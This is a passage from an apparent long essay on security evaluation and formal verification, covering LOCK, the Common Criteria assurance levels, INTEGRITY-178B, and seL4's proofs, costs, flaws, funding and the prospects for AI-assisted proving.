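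A 90-day study of the guard's flaws shows how narrow the original specification had been. Developers, testers and the formal team together found about 205 flaws, of which only 24, or 12%, concerned multilevel security. Formal specification and proof found about half of those 24. The formal team found only 39 flaws of all types, or 19%, with between a third and half as much effort as the testers. Smith says the formal team was also much harder to replace, because productive members usually needed a graduate degree, while beginners could soon become useful testers. The 19% is not the formal team's share of the security problems, because many of the other flaws affected functions that had little to do with secrecy. The customer still needed all the flaws fixed before the machine was useful.

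LOCK's architecture also reached private buyers through Sidewinder, a firewall that Secure Computing announced in late 1994. Sidewinder examined traffic between a company's network and the Internet, and used type enforcement to force the traffic through its checks. Smith describes it as essentially the mail guard's architecture in a commercial package, but he doesn't say that the proofs came with it. Companies that had no use for military labels could use the same kind of table to contain a hijacked program, so at least one part of an A1 project was worth selling to them.

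### What the funding changed

Public money seems to be part of the reason LOCK survived and the vendor's system, which depended on the market, did not. In 1991 LOCK was unreliable and had no obvious use, and a company that judged it by expected sales would probably have cancelled it. The NSA kept paying, although LOCK's managers knew that long delays could still get the project cancelled. By 1994 the NSA had a machine that its own users wanted.

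However, the funding was less neatly divided than that, because Secure Computing had paid for the networking itself, and the mail guard could not have existed without it. The company was a small contractor that needed something to sell, and it had noticed a need for networking that the Orange Book's drafters could not have foreseen in 1983, when shared computers with terminals were still the norm.

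Differences between the products, apart from their funding, could also explain the outcome. Digital offered a safer way to run VMS, which its customers could already run without the kernel. The mail guard did something that ordinary products could not do safely, for users who were otherwise carrying disks from one room to another. SCOMP, Honeywell's earlier secure computer, supports this explanation, since it had government money and an A1 rating but few buyers. Digital might have found buyers for a mail guard, and its kernel might have sold as poorly as SCOMP even with NSA funding. We cannot tell from two projects whether funding or the type of product mattered more.

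The public money did not cover the A1 evaluation. Secure Computing expected the NSA to pay for it, since the project was the NSA's own, but Smith recalls that the agency was not "institutionally prepared" to do so. The company was too new and too poor to risk the cost itself, because evaluators might have demanded expensive revisions to the documents or rejected parts of the design. Instead, it gave its specifications and analyses directly to customers, and the NSA and other military buyers accepted them alongside the results of independent tests. This was sensible for agencies with their own experts, but most companies could not have judged the documents.

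The NSA also did not pay to keep the technology up to date. Smith had heard that mail guards were still in military command centres around 2007, but their software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to redo the work in a more portable form. In his view, it turned instead to SELinux, which adds mandatory access control to the Linux operating system, and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet".

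## Common Criteria: seven levels and where buyers stopped

Orange Book evaluations were free, but only for American vendors. Canada and several European countries ran their own schemes, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to have the same product evaluated twice. In the 1990s these governments agreed to replace the national schemes with a single one, the Common Criteria. Under it, vendors choose what to claim about a product and pay a commercial laboratory to check the claims. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Anderson's textbook, traces the practice of charging vendors to a previous European scheme, whose designers wanted to save public money and encourage competition.

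### How a product gets a certificate

Suppose a company makes a firewall and wants a certificate for it.

1. The company defines the target of evaluation, which is exactly what the laboratory will examine. It might be one version of the software on one model of hardware.
2. It writes a security target, a document that lists the threats the firewall should counter, the conditions the company takes for granted, the security functions and the evidence it will supply.
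3. It hires a licensed laboratory to check the firewall against that document.
4. A government body reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate, along with a certification report.

Many kinds of product already have a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements that a vendor can build into its security target. Anyone may propose one, and one exists for the tags that identify household rubbish bins. Countries that have signed the recognition agreement accept each other's certificates, within limits, which spares the vendor a second evaluation. Lipner counted 17 countries that evaluated products and nine more that accepted the results.

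Much of the examination concerns paperwork. According to *sec-certs* (2023), an academic study of certified products, the scheme focuses on how the vendor developed the product, on the assumption that a correct process will probably produce a secure result. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) describes how thorough the examination was, not how much the vendor claimed. In principle, a login program could receive a high level for the single claim that it locks an account after five wrong tries.

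### What each level requires

The table shows the seL4 project's summary of the requirements at each level and the number of current products at that level in July 2025, from Common Criteria's *Certified Products List*. The counts include products with a plus sign after their level, which means the vendor met some extra requirements. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with defined terms, such as a state diagram, while a formal one uses mathematics.

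| Level | What the vendor must supply about the design and code | Current products |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic description of the security functions | 20 |
| EAL2 | A fuller description, with a basic design | 255 |
| EAL3 | A summary of all the functions, with the architecture | 102 |
| EAL4 | A complete description, a design divided into modules, and the code | 373 |
| EAL5 | The description and modular design in semi-formal notation | 353 |
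| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy, a complete semi-formal design, and a mapping to all the code | 171 |
| EAL7 | A formal description and design as well, with proofs that they match each other and the policy | 5 |

The other 507 products on the list have no level from 1 to 7. They include all 181 that the United States had certified.

EAL6 is the first level to require formal methods, but only for the policy, the rules that the product should enforce. Even at EAL7, the proofs cover only the design, and the vendor can show informally that the code follows it. If the design locks an account after five wrong tries but a programmer types 50 instead of 5, the proof is still valid. The laboratory's testers would probably notice that mistake but could miss subtler ones.

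The Orange Book's class A1 had the same gap as EAL7. The seL4 project benefits from pointing out the gap in EAL7, since its own proof extends to the code and beyond, but it describes the requirements accurately.

### Why general-purpose operating systems stopped around EAL4

When Anderson wrote his chapter, around 2007, EAL4 was the highest level that commercial products commonly reached, and he knew of one smart-card operating system at EAL6. The table suggests why a company like Microsoft would stop at EAL4. Up to that level, a vendor can mostly describe the product it already has. At EAL5 it has to restate the design in semi-formal notation, and at EAL6 it has to relate that design to all the code, a huge task for an operating system with millions of lines. According to Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the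 NSA also takes part in the United States from EAL5 upwards, so a vendor that goes higher has a second set of evaluators to satisfy.

Even the EAL4 certificates covered less than customers might have thought. Vendors submitted Windows and Linux in very restricted configurations, typically a workstation with no network connection and no removable disks. Anderson says such an evaluation showed little more than that the login worked and users could not open each other's files. The evaluation also didn't cover the monthly security patches, so customers who wanted to keep the evaluated version had to leave known holes open. Hospitals once had to use an obsolete configuration for a similar reason, and attackers used hospital PCs in what Anderson calls the first real distributed denial-of-service attack.

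He also gives a calculation that explains why more testing would not have helped much. Suppose an operating system has a million bugs, and a tester needs on average a billion hours to find any particular one. An attacker who can spare 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug:

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1.

A defender with 10 million hours a year will find 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of the total. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is therefore 1%, so the defender will almost certainly lose despite doing 10,000 times as much work as the attacker.

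Anderson's model assumes that bugs are independent, though he admits that real ones are not. If 90% of the bugs are of one kind and a new programming tool blocks that kind, the defender removes 900,000 at once. But 100,000 remain, and the time the attacker needs to find the next one rises only from one year to ten. Anderson concludes that an army should trust something simple enough to verify, such as a mail guard.

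By July 2025 the official list had 176 products at EAL6 or above, all but one of them certified by France, Germany or the Netherlands. Most are probably chips and smart cards, which have private buyers with their own reasons to pay. Chips and smart cards account for 712 entries on the whole list, compared with 39 for operating systems.

### Claims the vendor chooses

A high level can't make up for a weak set of claims, and the level alone doesn't show how demanding the claims are. Anderson compares several protection profiles that all specify EAL4+. One for cash machines, written in 1999, left out many problems that were well known at the time and included no security policy. The German government's profile for the cards that doctors and nurses use to log on to hospital computers listed the likely physical and electronic attacks in detail and matched each protection to a purpose.

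A vendor can also leave the vulnerable part of a product out of the evaluation. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) describe the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant computer in which banks kept their encryption keys. It had the highest rating under FIPS-140, a US government scheme for encryption equipment, where vendors also choose the laboratory. The evaluators had checked the hardware and core software, but not the vulnerable IBM program that banks ran on the computer.

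That program was supposed to release a strong, 112-bit key only after encrypting it with another strong key. The device also supported older 56-bit keys, which an attacker can find by trying every possibility, and it refused to use those to release strong ones. However, a strong key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the device did not check that the halves belonged together. Attackers could have it generate two 56-bit keys, find both by trial, and join them into a key that the device accepted as strong. The search took two days in 2001. It needs at most 2⁵⁷ attempts because each half can be found separately, compared with 2¹¹² for a genuine strong key. Attackers could then have the device encrypt its other keys with the joined key and read them all. The rated protection did not prevent this because the attack did not require opening the case.

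Payment terminals failed more simply. The relevant Common Criteria profile required a terminal to detect, with high probability, any device added to record customers' PINs, or to respond automatically to protect the PINs. Murdoch and his colleagues found they could defeat the Ingenico i3300 by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paper clip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The terminal had a compartment at the back where a thief could hide the recorder. Criminals had carried out similar attacks.

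The vendor advertised this terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked for the certification report, nobody would give it to them, and they could not find out which laboratory had written it. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal for a scheme run by the British payments industry, and no government body had reviewed the work. The industry called such products "evaluated" rather than "certified". Visa refused to withdraw its approval, and the British government replied that the evaluation was not its problem because nobody had registered it.

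This is only partly evidence against the Common Criteria, since the terminals had not gone through the step meant to keep laboratories honest. But a shopkeeper who sees "Common Criteria evaluated" in a brochure has no practical way to know that. The official scheme also has the same conflict of interest. Vendors want a laboratory that asks few questions and finishes quickly, and the main deterrent to lax evaluation is that a government can revoke the laboratory's licence. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no government that had done so, and they report that stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

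Buyers may not mind, because a certificate can be useful to them even if the product is poor. When a bank's customer disputes a payment, the bank can cite the certificate in court as evidence that its equipment works. Banks often did this without disclosing the laboratory's report, so the customer's experts could not check what the laboratory had examined. The customer bore the loss, despite not having chosen the terminal or hired the laboratory.

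Having governments hire the laboratories themselves would not necessarily remove bias, because governments can also want a particular result. Anderson describes a British health service trial of two encryption products. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wanted software that would let the authorities recover the keys. By his account, the product with this feature cost £100,000 and produced nothing usable, while a £3,000 Danish product without it worked. A company with an evaluation licence then reported the opposite. Anderson does not know whether GCHQ told the company what to write or the company guessed what GCHQ wanted.

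### INTEGRITY-178B, the operating system at EAL6+

In November 2008, Green Hills Software (2008) announced that INTEGRITY-178B was the first operating system certified at EAL6+. It is a separation kernel, which mainly keeps a computer's partitions apart, and a system designer decides in advance which of them may communicate. It has no file system or user logins, so it is much simpler than Windows.

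It was intended for customers who had to protect classified information from sophisticated attackers. The NSA published a protection profile for them in 2007. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the first government-approved profile for a product at "high robustness", the top US category.

The vendor and the government shared the cost. Green Hills sponsored the evaluation, and US rules required developers to pay the laboratory. The laboratory, part of the contractor SAIC, began examining the source code in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008), and finished in April 2008. It had to invent much of its method during the evaluation because the standard gave no procedure for many of the profile's requirements. NSA staff then attacked the kernel with the same kinds of tools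 the laboratory had used and some they had built themselves.

Green Hills could also use some of the work in aviation. The same operating system met the most stringent level of DO-178B, the rules for aircraft software, and its automated tests exercised every instruction and branch in the code. A vendor with no aviation customers would have had to pay for such tests from security sales alone.

The NSA team concluded that the kernel could resist an attacker with "high attack potential", the strongest category. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme for the NSA, recorded this in its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008). The result supports the third premise of the precedent better than LOCK did, because outside experts attacked the finished product. But NIAP doesn't report how many people took part, how long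 they spent or what they tried, so it is hard to judge how severe the test was.

The result also applies only to one version of the kernel, on one type of card with one PowerPC processor, with no device drivers running at full privilege. It holds only if the partitions are set up correctly. The kernel can close most covert channels and slow the rest, though this makes it somewhat slower. But NIAP warned that a customer who needed a specific limit on leakage would have to do more analysis and get details from Green Hills under a separate contract. The evaluation assumed that programs on the kernel were trustworthy enough, given the data they handled, not to exploit any remaining channels.

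Strictly speaking, INTEGRITY never reached EAL6. The NSA's profile replaced several standard requirements with its own, and the validation report states that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any" EAL. Green Hills still advertised it as EAL6+, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), for a later version, also uses that label. The profile's own requirements were demanding, but the label is a poor way to compare INTEGRITY with a smart card at EAL6+.

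In 2011, the year of that second certificate, NIAP withdrew the profile. It cited concerns about the scalability, cost and complexity of using separation kernels on complex commodity platforms, and said it had based the decision on research by the NSA's vulnerability analysts. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German competitor of Green Hills, told Avionics International that NIAP had come to consider any profile inadequate at EAL5 and above because of the environment in which customers deploy such systems. He also argued that high levels were not sufficient for cybersecurity anyway, but SYSGO did not have the certificate and so had an interest in playing down its value.

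NIAP's published objection seems to concern PCs, whereas INTEGRITY had passed on a small embedded card. Green Hills had spent three years on an evaluation to the government's highest standard, which the government abandoned three years later. The company may not have suffered much, since Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* on its website still describes INTEGRITY as the "first and only" operating system certified against the profile, and no competitor can now make that untrue. But the next vendor had less reason to make the same investment. Work on such profiles continued in Europe. EURO-MILS's *Multiple Independent Levels of Security* (2016) set a minimum of EAL5 with additions, and an EU research programme funded another profile, certMILS's *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile* (2018).

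### The American retreat

The US government was also losing faith in evaluations of ordinary products. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. By 2005 some of the national schemes doubted that the process worked. Their members eventually decided that detailed examinations and the design documents they required had brought no benefit.

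Lipner gives no figures for this. He cites a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference, where speakers had little reason to criticize the scheme, but comparing flaws in similar products with and without certificates would provide better evidence. The finding also comes from a period when commercial products rarely went beyond EAL4. It is a good reason to doubt that documents alone make a large operating system secure, but it has little bearing on a small kernel that NSA staff have tried to break.

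According to an encyclopedia article, *IEC 15408*, most member countries endorsed a plan in September 2012 to limit mutual recognition to EAL2 and move away from levels. Under the current rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognize certificates up to EAL4, but only for products that follow a profile developed jointly by an approved international group. Without such a profile, other members only have to treat a certificate at EAL3 or higher as EAL2. A vendor who pays for an EAL6 certificate in France therefore can't count on the United States recognizing it above EAL2.

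In early 2014 the US scheme declared that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test specific features instead. NIAP released a heavily revised operating-system profile in 2015, and *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a later version. Oracle's publicity shows how far expectations had fallen. After September 2001 the company advertised its products as "Unbreakable" and claimed that each of its fourteen security evaluations represented an extra million dollars of investment. It stopped when people found ways to break the products. Oracle later announced that Oracle Linux 7 had been certified against the NIAP profile at EAL1.

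There is a reasonable case for these narrow profiles. Every vendor of a given type of product faces the same tests, so a buyer can compare the results, and a vendor can't omit an awkward claim. Precise tests also leave less room for the arguments over wording that delayed Orange Book evaluations. If the tests are cheap enough to repeat, the certificate can apply to the version customers are buying. Murdoch and colleagues wanted to restrict manufacturers' freedom to choose the type and level of certification. A compulsory profile does some of that, although the vendor still chooses and pays the laboratory.

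The objection to these tests is that they check whether features work, while attackers mostly look for mistakes that no feature list mentions. A tester can confirm that five wrong passwords lock an account without ever trying a password of 257 characters. This may matter little for something as large as Windows, because Anderson's calculation suggests that even a far more expensive examination would have missed most of the bugs. The calculation doesn't apply to a kernel small enough for engineers to analyse completely. More scrutiny of such a kernel could have provided real assurance, but by 2014 NIAP had already withdrawn the profile that required it.

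### The two schemes in 2026

The United States still certifies products. In June 2026 it certified the operating system of some Juniper network switches. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of certificates, lists the certificate at EAL1, valid for two years.

The European Union kept the upper levels and put the whole system into EU law as the EUCC. The older national schemes in the EU have been barred from issuing new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. The EUCC's two grades, "substantial" and "high", depend on how strong an attacker the evaluators considered when they looked for vulnerabilities. The Common Criteria rate this search from 1 to 5, and under the regulation, reposted by Glama, 1 and 2 count as substantial and 3 to 5 as high. The grades therefore put more weight on resistance to attack than on the quantity of design documents.

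"High" is a broad category, however. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* equates it with EAL4 through EAL7, so it could cover both an ordinary commercial product and one with a formally proved design. French EUCC certificates for identity-document software from May and June 2026 still use the old labels, specifying EAL4+ or EAL5+. QIMA, which sells certification services, also says that a certificate at either grade gives a product a presumption of conformity with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That could persuade many more vendors to seek certificates, but it gives them no reason to aim above "substantial" unless their customers or another law require it, and they can still write their own security targets.

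## seL4: a proved kernel built with public research money

Even EAL7 requires proofs only about a product's design. On 29 July 2009 a team at NICTA, a government-funded research centre in Australia, finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does only what its specification allows. In their paper that year, Klein, Heiser and colleagues say they know of no earlier proof like it for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Two decades earlier, LOCK's mathematicians had given up on specifying their system at the code level.

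### How seL4 divides a computer

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. In a mainstream system it contains the device drivers, the file system and the networking code, so a bug in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel runs these as ordinary programs in separate partitions. seL4 is a microkernel with only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Gernot Heiser, the professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) who founded the team, calls it "the assembly language of OSes", because developers have to add everything else themselves.

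A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, a token that names one object and the operations allowed on it. Suppose a printer driver has capabilities for the printer and for a buffer that it shares with a word processor. An attacker who takes over the driver can print rubbish and tamper with the buffer but cannot read the login program's memory, because the driver has no capability for it. A program that asks the kernel for something that uses memory must supply that memory from its own share, so it cannot use up the memory of other programs.

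Large programs that nobody has verified can therefore run on seL4 without endangering everything else. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks and must never let data pass between them. A copy of Linux, with about a million lines of code, handles the traffic and can reach only one of the networks. When the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines shuts down that copy, wipes the storage it used and starts a fresh copy with access to the other network, so even an attacker who controls Linux cannot move data between them.

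Klein's team modelled the manager's behaviour, assumed that every other program would attempt anything, and proved in three to four weeks that no data could cross in this model. Nobody had yet proved that the manager's C code matched the model, and the device ran on a version of seL4 for PC processors that had no proof at the time.

### From specification to machine code

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable model of how it does it, and the C code that runs on the machine. They generated the executable model from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation.

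For example, a kernel must choose which program runs next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any ready program or sit idle. The executable model searches a set of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready program. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

One description *refines* another if everything it can do is something the other allows. To prove this, the mathematicians define a relation *R* that matches the states of the two descriptions. Write *s* for a state of the detailed description and *σ* for the matching state of the abstract one. They have to show that:

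if *R*(*σ*, *s*) holds and the detailed system can move from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract system can move from *σ* to some *σ′* for which *R*(*σ′*, *s′*) holds.

If a detailed system matches an abstract one at the start and every step preserves the match, the detailed system can never do anything the abstract one forbids. The team proved that the executable model refines the abstract specification (the design proof) and that the C code refines the executable model (the code proof). Together, these proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification. In both proofs, user programs can make any change to the memory they can reach, so the proofs cover malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

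Most of the work in the design proof went into invariants, which are facts that stay true through every kernel operation. If the kernel keeps waiting programs in a linked list, one invariant is that each entry's backward link points to the entry before it. The mathematicians had to show that the functions that edit the list preserve this invariant and that no other part of the kernel breaks it. They proved more than 150 invariants. Many of the difficult ones concerned deletion, because the kernel must not reuse memory while anything still refers to its old contents.

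Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or suffer a buffer overflow. But the specification it follows could still allow something harmful. The team therefore also proved that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without permission), availability (it cannot deny others their resources) and confidentiality (it cannot read data without permission). A separate tool checks that the compiled machine code has the same meaning as the C code in the proof. Without that check, users would have to trust the compiler, which is many times larger than seL4.

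Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in seL4's C code, which had fewer than 9,000 lines. The code proof found another 144 that had gone unnoticed while capable students used the kernel every day. Most were simple, such as typing errors or a missed update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The design proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs. The team does not report how many hours of testing came first, so we can't conclude from these numbers that proof finds more bugs per hour than testing does.

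Older verified kernels had been slow. In the 1970s, researchers at UCLA simplified their secure Unix so much to make it provable that it ran about ten times slower. seL4 could pass a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related commercial kernel with hand-tuned code, although the team had not yet verified the fast version when it published that figure.

### What the proofs cover in 2026

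Each type of processor needs its own proofs, so the table shows the best-verified version of seL4 for each one. It combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in the foundation's *seL4 News* and the machine-code proof reported in Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021).

| Processor | C code follows the specification | Machine code follows the C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
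|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | Yes | No | No | No |

seL4's proofs apply only to particular configurations. On 32-bit Arm, for instance, the full set of proofs covers a version without virtual machine support, and versions with that support have only the proof about the C code. On x86, even that proof excludes the fast path, a shortcut for the most common messages. Someone who installs seL4 on an ordinary server therefore gets much less assurance than its reputation suggests.

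None of the proofs covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, which nearly all modern computers have. A multicore version was still in progress in March 2026. Real-time guarantees, which a car needs so that less important software cannot delay the brakes, require a different version of the kernel. Proofcraft, a company founded by the people who led the original proofs, finished the proof of that version's C code on RISC-V in 2026 and is now adapting the proof for 64-bit Arm.

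The confidentiality proofs also do not cover timing. A program with access to secrets can leak them by varying how heavily it uses the processor's cache, and another program can read the pattern by timing its own memory accesses. The mathematical description of the processor does not include how long instructions take, so no proof based on it can rule out this channel. Heiser's team has designed ways to close such channels that work only on suitable hardware.

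The proofs assume that the hardware works and that the boot code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel, so somebody has to verify their drivers or block the access in hardware.

These assumptions can fail. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw that affected verified versions on 32-bit Arm. A program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. Every earlier version had the flaw, but the proofs could not reveal it because they assumed correct cache maintenance. The two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give programs the capabilities this attack needs, so many real systems were probably safe.

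The same release fixed a worse flaw in an unverified x86 version. A hostile virtual machine and its monitor could together use the flaw to run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. None of these flaws contradicts the theorems. But seL4 has needed several security patches even though its proofs are stronger than class A1 required, so Schell's claim that a properly evaluated system should never need one looks doubtful.

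### What the proof cost

Published figures for the cost of seL4 differ mainly because they count different things. The 2009 paper gives this breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, documenting and coding the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools, libraries and a mathematical model of C | 9 |
| The design proof | 8 |
| The code proof | Under 3 |

The two proofs together took 11 person-years, the figure Heiser still uses. The entries in the table add up to about 22 person-years. Klein gives a total of around 25, which includes exploratory work and models the team never used. Those inclusions probably explain the difference.

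Klein converts the 25 person-years into about $700 per line of code, and the 12 he attributes to the kernel's own proof into less than $350. Both figures imply that a person-year cost about $250,000. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on Heiser's blog, gives less than $400 per line for design, coding and proof, excluding the tools. That is consistent with Klein's figures, since 13.2 person-years at $250,000 each, spread over 8,700 lines, come to about $380 per line.

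The team often compares these figures with $1,000 a line for conventional high-assurance software. Little evidence supports that number. Klein takes it from a 2004 conference paper and applies it to EAL6 evaluations. According to the 2016 post, Green Hills, the maker of INTEGRITY, estimated about $1,000 a line for its own kernel, from design to certification. But the 2009 paper gives the industry's rule of thumb for EAL6 as $10,000 a line, or $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4. On Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* page, the seL4 team uses $1,000 and gets $8.7 million.

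Even if $1,000 is right, the seL4 figures leave out the cost of an outside evaluation, and the lowest ones also leave out the cost of the tools. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but notes that seL4's proof covers all of the kernel's behaviour, not just selected security properties. The safest conclusion is that a team that already has the tools can prove a small kernel's code for no more than the cost of conventional high assurance.

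The comparison with ordinary software is more reliable. Experienced university researchers had built Pistachio, an unverified kernel, a few years earlier in about 6 person-years, compared with 13.2 for seL4, excluding work on its tools. The 2016 post therefore estimates that an unverified kernel costs a half to a third as much. It notes that the Pistachio figure excludes later bug-fixing, so the real gap may be smaller.

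Developers also have to update the proof as the code changes. In 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C, but not the kernel's other 1,200 lines, which were start-up code. All the proof files had reached about 500,000 lines by 2015 and well over a million by 2026, while the kernel grew by no more than about a third. Much of the proof's growth came from proving new properties and covering new processors.

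A small change to the kernel can take a lot of work to re-verify. One addition changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proofs took a person-year. By contrast, when the team added a simple operation that combined several existing ones, writing it took a day and proving it took less than a week.

Size is an even bigger obstacle. Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as large would take 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Splitting a system into independent modules that can be verified separately helps, but a microkernel has few such parts. In 2010, Klein thought the techniques might work for hundreds of thousands of lines of well-structured code within a few years, but not for the millions of lines in many real products.

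### What AI provers could save

Reducing the work of proof would have saved little on LOCK, but it could save far more on a kernel like seL4. The seL4 team estimated in 2009 that it could build and prove a similar kernel in 8 person-years, including 6 on proof. The total would fall to 5 person-years if AI did half of the proof work, and to 2 if it did all of it, a third of what the unverified Pistachio kernel took. Ammann's plan to have AI write the proofs could therefore save more work on this kind of verification than on the kind the Orange Book required.

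AI is well suited to writing these proofs because nobody has to trust it. Isabelle, the software that checks the seL4 proofs, rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2026 researchers tested two AI systems, AutoReal and Stepwise, on theorems from seL4. AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%), and Stepwise proved 77.6% of its test set. These results don't show which system is better unless both were tested on the same theorems.

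The seL4 proofs have been public since July 2014, so the public code used to train a model may include the human proofs of the theorems in its test, which could also inflate such scores. A better test would use proofs completed after the model's training ended, such as the 2026 confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

A system that proves 77.6% of the theorems saves less than that share of the labour. In 2009 the seL4 team could prove many of its simpler invariants automatically, and it spent most of its effort on a smaller number of difficult ones. The test theorems are also known to be true and already in the right form, whereas the team had to work out which invariants it needed, and often found that a plausible one was false because the design had a bug. About 80% of the 8 person-years spent on the design proof went into establishing invariants. An AI prover that only fills in proofs of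 correct statements would save part of that time, but someone would still have to find the statements.

The code proof is probably easier to automate, and Heiser's colleagues made progress on it without AI. They designed Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the code is correct. A file system written in Cogent needed 0.6 person-years of labour per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the team had fully verified only two of the file system's functions, and the Cogent programs used about twice as much processor time as hand-written ones.

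AI could be more useful for maintaining proofs, since a prover could adapt an existing proof to a new processor. This would help seL4's developers, who have had to wait for money to do such work. In 2022 Proofcraft had funding to prove the invariants for 64-bit Arm but was still looking for money for the design and code proofs. Cheaper proofs alone would not have prevented the cache flaw, because somebody first had to question the assumption and describe how the hardware really behaves.

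### Who paid for seL4

NICTA's team developed seL4 between 2005 and 2009 with money from the Australian government and some from the US Air Force. In 2006 NICTA also spun out a company, Open Kernel Labs, to sell an earlier, unverified kernel, which ended up on billions of Qualcomm chips and Apple devices. Customers were willing to buy a good microkernel without a proof, while seL4 depended on research grants. This doesn't show that they would have refused to pay for the proof, because Open Kernel Labs was sold before seL4 had much chance to reach them.

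CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later took over NICTA and placed the team in its digital arm, Data61. DARPA became an important funder through HACMS, a programme in which experts attacked vehicles running seL4, and through a successor programme, CASE. In May 2021 CSIRO disbanded the team as part of a restructuring that put up to 70 jobs at risk.

Sadler reports in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, explained the decision to a Senate committee. Marshall said that seL4 was "very mature" and open source, so it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry or gain a national benefit from it. CSIRO had concluded that a company based on seL4 was not feasible in Australia, and it was giving priority to AI. Marshall also regretted that the microkernel had gone into two billion mobile devices for a one-off fee, with no royalties.

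Heiser had disputed part of this on his blog before the hearing. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, he argued that seL4 was ready for use but far from finished, since nobody had verified it for multicore processors or closed its timing channels. CSIRO had returned US Air Force money meant for work on timing. In *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), written after the hearing, he pointed out that the two billion devices contained the earlier kernel, not seL4, and that his team had already produced several start-ups. He also said that CSIRO was undermining its own AI priority, because makers of self-driving cars were adopting seL4 to protect their AI systems from hackers.

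Heiser was defending his own team, but later events support his view that the work was unfinished. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm took until 2026, and the multicore proof is still incomplete. Marshall had a better case on the commercial prospects, because governments still pay for much of the proof work. Yet that is also an argument for public funding. Anybody can copy an open-source kernel and its proofs, so a company that paid for them would struggle to recover the cost. Australia faced the same difficulty on a larger scale, since many of the beneficiaries were American defence projects and Chinese carmakers. Marshall had to show a benefit to Australia, which makes his decision easier to understand.

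UNSW kept the team going with six months of funding. According to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and a Singaporean state research agency had reportedly shown interest in acquiring the team. The core team shrank from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later and 22 in January 2022. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Foundation*, called the episode "a near-death experience" and warned against relying on a single organisation.

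The seL4 Foundation, which collects fees from companies that use seL4, had started in April 2020 partly to reduce that risk. In Heiser's comparison of seL4 budgets for 2022, the foundation had 4% of the total, UNSW's team 15% and an emerging industry consortium 81%. He expected public money to keep funding research and industry to pay for deployment.

That is roughly the situation in 2026, although governments pay for more than basic research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and DARPA support the verification of seL4. Germany's Cyberagentur, an agency funded by the defence and interior ministries, is paying for the multicore proof. Industry mostly funds products. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024, and MEP uses it in a voice system for air traffic control. Defence customers also use it, including the Australian Army, which has it in its communications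 equipment.

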